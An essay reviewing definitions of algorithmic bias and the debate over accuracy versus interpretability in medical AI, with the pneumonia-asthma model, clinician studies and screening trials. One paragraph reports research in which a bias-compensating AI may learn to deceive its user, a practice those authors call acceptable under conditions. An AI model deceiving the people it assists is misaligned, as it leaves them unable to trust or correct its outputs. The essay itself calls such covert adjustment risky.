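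Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, finds Friedman and Nissenbaum's three 1996 categories of bias too coarse. One of her examples is Street Bump, a smartphone app that detected potholes so that a city could repair its roads more fairly. Wealthier neighborhoods had more smartphones and so reported more bumps. The resulting bias could count as any of the three types. Danks and London's scheme does a little better, since the uneven reports are clearly a problem with the input data. But a city that takes few reports to mean few potholes is also making an interpretation error. Danks and London accept that their sources of bias can overlap.

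Stinson also names a source of bias that Danks and London leave out, the choice of problem. She discusses researchers who tried to predict criminality from photographs of faces. Better data would not have fixed that project, because its purpose was the main mistake. Fazelpour and Danks added this source in 2021. They imagine a university that wants to predict "student success". If it measures success by first-year grades, it may underrate minority students who face extra difficulties in their first year. Second-year grades might be fairer.

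The philosopher Thomas Kelly (2022), in *Bias*, also explains bias in terms of norms and standards, but he requires the departure from them to be systematic. This is an improvement, because under the 2017 wording a single random departure seems to count as a bias. Fazelpour and Danks also include "systematic" in their definition.

Even so, the definition may be too broad. The reviewer of Kelly's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews imagines a basketball referee who always mistakes one kind of foul for another, equally often for both teams. The referee departs systematically from the rules, but most people would call that incompetence, not bias. In reply to similar cases, Kelly says he is trying to capture what is theoretically important and can depart from ordinary usage at the margins. Danks and London could say the same, though their definition departs further from it. Kelly also thinks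 "bias" has a harmless sense, as when people speak of a biased coin. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing one.

Kelly's work also raises a difficulty for using one bias to offset another, because a process can be biased even if its outcome is not. A reviewer for Public Discourse (2023) gives the example of a pollster who surveys a single city without knowing that it is perfectly representative of the country, so the poll is accurate by luck. A biased process hardly matters in the disease survey, since the officials only want the right number. A job applicant may also care about the process, and might object to losing points for race even if a later step gave them back.

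### Whether a neutral definition blunts complaints

Few critics seem to have addressed the 2017 paper directly. The main exception is Edenberg and Wood (2023), in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*. They agree that engineers should specify what has gone wrong, where, and for whom, but they object to making "bias" a neutral word. Members of the public who demand an end to algorithmic bias usually mean racism, sexism and other prejudice. If bias is any deviation from a standard, nobody can eliminate it, and a company can dismiss the demand as naive. Edenberg and Wood compare this to treating people as if they had asked for "round squares".

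*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, a 2025 article in the journal *Bioethics*, makes the related argument that people will hear "bias" as an accusation even when the speaker intends a neutral description, and that if the word did stop sounding like an accusation, a useful social norm against discrimination might weaken as well.

These are fair warnings, but Danks and London do not excuse discrimination. They say that the worries about racial bias in risk scores are "very real". Their definition also makes it harder for a company to advertise an unbiased algorithm, because the company has to say which standard the algorithm meets. The more serious problem is that their choice of word seems unnecessary, since they could have made nearly all their arguments about "deviations" and left "bias" with its usual meaning. Engineers who adopt their definition would do well to say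 "discrimination" when they find it.

Danks and London say that the choice of standard depends on values and that technology cannot make it, but they do not say who should. According to Fazelpour and Danks, developers in practice often leave such choices to whoever ordered the algorithm, which may be a bank or a court. The people the algorithm scores may have no say. Fazelpour and Danks also argue that disagreement is harder to handle in software than in politics, because people with different values can often support the same policy, but even a small difference in values usually leads to a different algorithm.

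The Bioethics article proposes a strict test for those who want to impose a standard on others through laws, guidelines or activism. An algorithm would count as biased only if nobody could reasonably dispute that using it wrongfully causes or worsens an unjust inequality. One example is a bank that lends less often to an ethnic minority because past discrimination has left that minority with lower incomes and weaker credit histories. People with different theories of justice disagree about whether the bank's algorithm is biased. Under this test the least demanding reasonable theory prevails, so the bank might well be free to continue. The test protects people from having a contested morality forced on them, but it makes the existing distribution hard to challenge.

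### From weapons to speed limits

The UNIDIR primer applies the 2017 definition and all five sources to autonomous weapons. In one example, a commander thinks a weapon distinguishes friendly ships from hostile ones, but it fires on any ship that crosses a boundary. It will fire on friendly ships that cross the line and spare hostile ones that stay outside. The primer also argues that weapons reviews may miss such problems, because they tend to examine a weapon and its intended use but not the history of its training data. Danks and London had made a similar complaint about performance standards for cars.

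The primer is wrong to suggest that a random number generator might be the only way to eliminate all bias. By its own definition, a bank that approved loans at random would be biased, because its decisions would deviate badly from any standard of accuracy.

Fazelpour and Danks put more weight on injustice than the 2017 paper did. They say the right response to a bias deeply rooted in an institution is often to fix the institution, not the algorithm. They still reject giving up on algorithms, because even a biased one can be better than the human practice it replaces.

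Danks has also kept working on offsetting biases. In *Bias Mitigation via Compensation* (2024), Nandhini Swaminathan and Danks used game theory and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards, to study an AI system that compensates for its user's biases. Such a system may learn to deceive the user, which they argue is acceptable under certain conditions. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) gives a simple example of such compensation. A loan manager is too lenient toward applicants of his own race, so an algorithm that has learned this gives those applicants lower credit scores.

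That is a risky way to correct a decision. An algorithm that subtracts five points makes the result fair only while the manager mentally adds five. If a fair-minded manager takes over, or the old one reforms, the applicants lose five points for their race. The manager also cannot correct a prejudice that the software's adjustment keeps him from noticing. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) support the broader point that engineers have to study the person and the algorithm together. In their formal model, adding a biased human decision-maker could reverse the usual relationship between an algorithm's design and the resulting decisions.

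The definition seems to have spread further than the list of five sources. Asma (2023), in *The Nature of Bias in Decision-Making*, puts it first among recent proposals. AI Myths' *AI can be objective or unbiased* cites it but mostly discusses harmful prejudice. There is little sign that the list of sources was widely used in 2025 and 2026. The Bioethics article uses a different descriptive definition of bias: unequal accuracy across groups.

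In 2026 The Cavalier Daily reported that Danks was still studying whether algorithms should compensate for human bias, for example in bail decisions. His example of a self-driving car and the speed limit fits the 2017 definition well. If the limit is 65 miles per hour and most people drive at 75, a car that keeps to 65 is unbiased by the legal standard but deviates from the flow of traffic, and perhaps from the safest speed. A car that keeps up with traffic is biased by the legal standard instead. Restricting the scope of use, which Danks and London suggest in the 2017 paper, would partly resolve this conflict. The company could keep its cars on roads where the legal speed is also a safe one, though it would have to give up some useful routes.

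## 2019: London's case for accurate medical AI that cannot explain itself

In January 2019 London published "Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions" in the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal. He argued that in medicine, tested accuracy should come before explanation. He disagreed with some writers who had argued that doctors should not rely on a system whose decisions cannot be explained, even if that meant using a less accurate one.

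### The argument

London begins with fields where it is reasonable to demand explanations. Structural engineers know nearly all the causes that determine whether a bridge will stand and can calculate their effects. When they explain a design, outsiders can check it and see that it is not arbitrary.

Doctors often know that a treatment works without knowing why. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have given lithium to stabilize mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. London cites Aristotle, who thought that a person with experience but no theory could get better results than a person with only theory.

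Medical theories have also done harm. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials proved them wrong. Another plausible theory led doctors to treat advanced breast cancer with high-dose chemotherapy and bone marrow transplants, which harmed patients. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although each had a theory behind it.

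Finally, doctors' own judgment is often opaque. When doctors decide how a patient's age and other illnesses should affect a treatment, they usually go beyond what trials have established, and they may not be able to explain how they reached the decision. The reasons they give afterwards may not be the ones that led to it.

London concludes that trust should rest on careful tests when knowledge of causes is this patchy. He writes that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice" unless those models' benefits to patients clearly outweigh the lost accuracy.

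Suppose 10,000 people take a test for a disease that 1% of them have. A model with 90% sensitivity detects 90 of the 100 people who have the disease, while a simpler model with 80% sensitivity detects 80. If both produce the same number of false alarms, choosing the simpler model means missing ten more sick people.

The comparison with drugs is imperfect because aspirin works in much the same way in every hospital, while a model may depend on local habits. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, point out that a powerful model can learn to use clues such as which machine took an X-ray or whether a lab ran a test on a weekend. Such clues may be useless elsewhere. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence for a model than for a drug, unless somebody keeps repeating the test.

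### The pneumonia model that rated asthmatics low-risk

Critics of black boxes often cite a project from the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, helped train models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home.

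The most accurate model was a neural network, a black box. On one set of records its AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted factors. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5. Another model consisted of readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

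Asthmatics with pneumonia really did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that sent them home because of their low risk scores would have taken away the care that was saving them. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it for asthma, but they feared that it had learned other dangerous patterns they could not see. They chose logistic regression instead, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk but let them change the weight by hand.

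London replies that the model correctly predicted the risk of death under standard care, which was lower for asthmatics. The records showed who died under that care, but deciding whom to send home requires knowing what would happen without hospital treatment.

To put invented numbers on this:

| | Die with usual hospital care | Would die if sent home |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia patients with asthma | 5% | 30% |
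| Other pneumonia patients | 11% | 14% |

A model that predicts the first column perfectly ranks the groups in the wrong order for the second.

Lasko and colleagues agree with London about the error. They note that the original researchers openly assumed that patients with a low risk in the hospital would also have a low risk at home. Changing the asthma weight by hand fixes one effect of this error, but the model still predicts risk in the hospital instead of risk at home.

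London adds that even a simple system would learn how dangerous untreated asthma is if its data included each patient's treatment. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) also says that such data would probably correct the pattern. This may be too optimistic, because if nearly every asthmatic went to intensive care, the records contain few who did not, and hospitals cannot ethically withhold care to collect that data.

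London is also a little unfair to Caruana and colleagues when he says they preferred less accurate models. That was true in the 1990s. In 2015 they returned to the records of 14,199 patients with a newer type of interpretable model, which scored 0.857. Random forests, a black-box method, scored 0.846. The new model gives each fact about a patient, and some pairs of facts, a separate risk score that doctors can read off a graph. It adds these to a baseline to get a total *s*, and the predicted risk of death is

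*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>)

A total of −2.2 means a risk of about 10%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which raises that risk to about 23% or more.

### Whether anyone would have noticed

The usual accuracy test would probably have missed the asthma problem. Researchers hold back some of their records and check the model's predictions against them, but hospitals had given asthmatics intensive care in those records too. A trial that sent home patients the model rated low-risk might have exposed the problem, but only after some of them died.

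Careful researchers could have found the problem without a readable model. They could have asked what the recorded deaths measured, or run the neural network on the same patient with and without asthma and compared the scores. But the second check only works for factors somebody thinks to test. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) reports that the newer model also rated patients with heart disease or a history of chest pain as lower-risk, probably because they too got care quickly. Nobody had noticed this in the 1990s, because the readable rules did not include it. *GAM Changer* (2021) reports that an interpretable model of the same data gave patients over 100 a lower risk than patients 20 years younger. Two black-box models had learned the same odd pattern, but it was harder to detect in them.

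The case seems to illustrate the need for both validation and interpretability, though London says it illustrates the need for validation "rather than" interpretability. The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the model's rules, and they needed a clear idea of the model's purpose to see why it was a problem. Caruana comes close to London's view on the importance of purpose when he says that an insurer setting aside money for future care would want the lower figure for asthmatics.

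London also warns that a readable model can make people overconfident. They may treat an association as a cause they can act on, as in the cough-syrup example of interpretation bias from his 2017 paper with Danks.

### What London requires instead

London does not ask doctors to trust any black box with a good score. He wants regulators to limit each system to the specific tasks for which tests have shown that it is accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers should

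- match the data and method to the decision the system will support;
- test it on several sets of data from varied settings, and look for the conditions in which it breaks down;
- compare it with standard care in prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start and measure outcomes that matter to them; and
- plan for continuing audits, because medical practice changes.

The tests on varied data address what the 2017 paper called transfer context bias, but several successful tests do not guarantee success at the next hospital, so the audits are essential. Lasko and colleagues describe models that fail at a second hospital, improve when engineers add that hospital's data, and then do little better than chance at a third. CheXNet, a well-known model for reading chest X-rays, performed worse at other sites even after its developers corrected an error in how they had separated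 their training and test images.

### The defense of interpretability

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, use London's own phrase against him, arguing that a blanket preference for accurate black boxes could itself be a lethal prejudice. Patients benefit only if doctors act sensibly on a system's output, and people are more likely to reject an algorithm's advice, even good advice, if they find the algorithm opaque.

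The earlier example shows how this might happen. Suppose doctors act on 80% of the black box's correct warnings and 95% of the simpler model's. The black box then leads to treatment for 0.8 × 90 = 72 sick people, and the simpler model for 0.95 × 80 = 76. With these sensitivities, the simpler model leads to treatment for more sick people if doctors act on its correct warnings over 12.5% more often, in relative terms, than on the black box's.

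This is a good objection to choosing a model by accuracy alone, but a weaker one to London's full proposal, because a prospective trial measures how patients fare when doctors use the system and how often those doctors ignore it. If the simpler model saved more patients in such a trial, London would have no reason to prefer the black box. Hatherley and colleagues do not reject black boxes either. They also cite a study of citizens' juries in which participants were less inclined to put explanations ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

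The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin questions whether doctors need to choose between accuracy and interpretability. As Hatherley and colleagues report, she argues that interpretable models are often as accurate as black boxes when the data consist of meaningful items such as age and blood pressure, and that engineers who understand a model can improve it. She would allow a black box in high-stakes decisions only if no interpretable model could match it.

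Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, object that explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best of them can equal the best model overall but never beat it. This is true, but the difference in accuracy may be zero, and engineers with limited data may not find the best model of either kind. The pneumonia records support Rudin, since the interpretable model did at least as well as the black boxes. Images are a harder test for her view, although she cites several studies in which researchers made image models more interpretable with little loss of accuracy. London's "lethal prejudice" applies only where accuracy falls, so he and Rudin may disagree more about how often that happens than about principle.

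### Allies and a review of the debate

Other ethicists support London. According to the editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare*, Pierce and colleagues argue that accuracy is enough to justify relying on a system in daily practice. They think the best reason to seek explanations is to improve the care of future patients.

Blackman and Veerapen's review in *BMC Medical Informatics and Decision Making* covers 34 publications and finds neither a consensus nor a trend over time. It presents London as the leading opponent of requiring explanations and the philosopher Luciano Floridi as the leading supporter. Floridi wants to add explainability to the four traditional principles of medical ethics: autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice.

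Blackman and Veerapen mostly side with London. They point out that about half of the recommendations in clinical guidelines rest on expert opinion without direct evidence, and that patients regularly consent to treatment for conditions whose cause nobody knows. But they oppose black boxes that decide without a clinician, because a patient should be able to understand and appeal a decision. *“Just” accuracy?* (2022) similarly argues that fair procedure requires explainability when AI is used to allocate scarce medical resources. A patient who loses a place in intensive care is owed reasons that a patient whose X-ray was read correctly may not be. London's essay deals mainly with diagnosis and prediction, and says little about allocation.

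Keeping a clinician in charge protects patients only if the clinician can spot a bad recommendation, and Danks worries about radiologists who must sign off AI diagnoses without time to check them. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, defend transparency because it could let practitioners examine how a model reached its advice and challenge it. Researchers can test whether explanations help practitioners do this.

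### Do explanations help clinicians catch mistakes?

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran a randomized study of this question, published in JAMA in December 2023. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. The participants saw some cases without AI, some with a reasonably accurate model, and some with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older, according to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. About half the participants also saw a heatmap, which highlights the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model.

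| | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model, with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, with heatmap | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, accuracy was about 2.3 points higher when clinicians saw heatmaps, but the improvement was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Some heatmaps highlighted clearly irrelevant features, such as low bone density, and clinicians still followed the model. Healthcare Dive reported that nearly 67% of participants did not know that models could be systematically biased, so training might improve the result.

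The study supports London against anyone who thinks adding an explanation makes a black box safe. It is weaker evidence against Rudin, because a heatmap only approximates what a black box does, whereas the pneumonia researchers could read their model's actual rules and had time to study them before any patient was involved.

Later reviews have also found mixed results. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

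Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies. Explanations increased clinicians' trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. But only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong answers, and two of those found a benefit. Both used explanations designed to make clinicians reconsider, for instance by presenting contrasting arguments. In another study, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases where researchers had deliberately made its answer wrong. Most of the 51 studies were small, and the reviewers rated about 60% as having a high risk of bias. The evidence is enough to reject the idea that explanations reliably help clinicians catch errors, but not to conclude that better explanations never will.

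### A trial of the kind London wants

Breast screening shows why testing the model alone is not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were wrong unusually often, so these figures are not predictions of accuracy in a clinic.

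The Swedish MASAI trial tested a real system in ordinary screening. Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software sorted mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist usually read the low-risk mammograms, and two read the high-risk ones.

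The researchers published the trial's main results in The Lancet in January 2026. They counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and are often aggressive. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. This showed that AI-supported screening was no worse, but the difference was too small to prove it was better. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. An earlier analysis had found that AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

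This is close to what London asked for, because it compares whole ways of working and measures an outcome that matters to patients. But the results apply only to one AI system in one country's screening program, so a hospital with different equipment or less experienced radiologists would need its own checks.

### What US rules require

US rules do not generally require trials like MASAI. Most medical AI devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Companies often do this with stored images or records, without following new patients.

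Some products face a more demanding test. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorized in 2018, examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and decides without a specialist whether to refer the patient. Its maker enrolled 900 people with diabetes in a trial at ten primary care sites. The system detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. The trial, which London cites in his essay, compared the software's results with expert readings of the images but did not measure whether patients kept more of their sight.

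One part of US law almost reverses London's priorities. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals is not regulated as a medical device if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for its advice. Software that analyzes medical images does not qualify. For other products, a company may be able to avoid FDA review partly by giving reasons for the software's advice, even if nobody has shown that those reasons help doctors catch errors.

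The FDA has moved closer to London's position on continuing oversight. Since a 2022 change in the law, it can approve a company's plan for future updates in advance, and the company can then make those updates without a new application. This partly answers the question of how regulators should treat software that keeps changing, which London and Danks left open in their proposal for cars.

### London's later work

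In a 2022 article in *Cell Reports Medicine*, London turned from individual models to the health systems around them. He argued that AI will inherit medicine's existing problems unless people deal with them directly, because those problems affect the data, the clinics that use the models, and developers' incentives. An accurate model may do little good in a hospital that cannot act on its predictions.

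London and the computer scientist Hoda Heidari later argued in "Beneficent Intelligence" (2024) that to benefit people, an AI system must help them pursue their own life plans while respecting their rights. They count deception, exploitation and unjustified paternalism among the ways it can fail. A trial that measures only deaths or missed cancers might not detect any of these failures.
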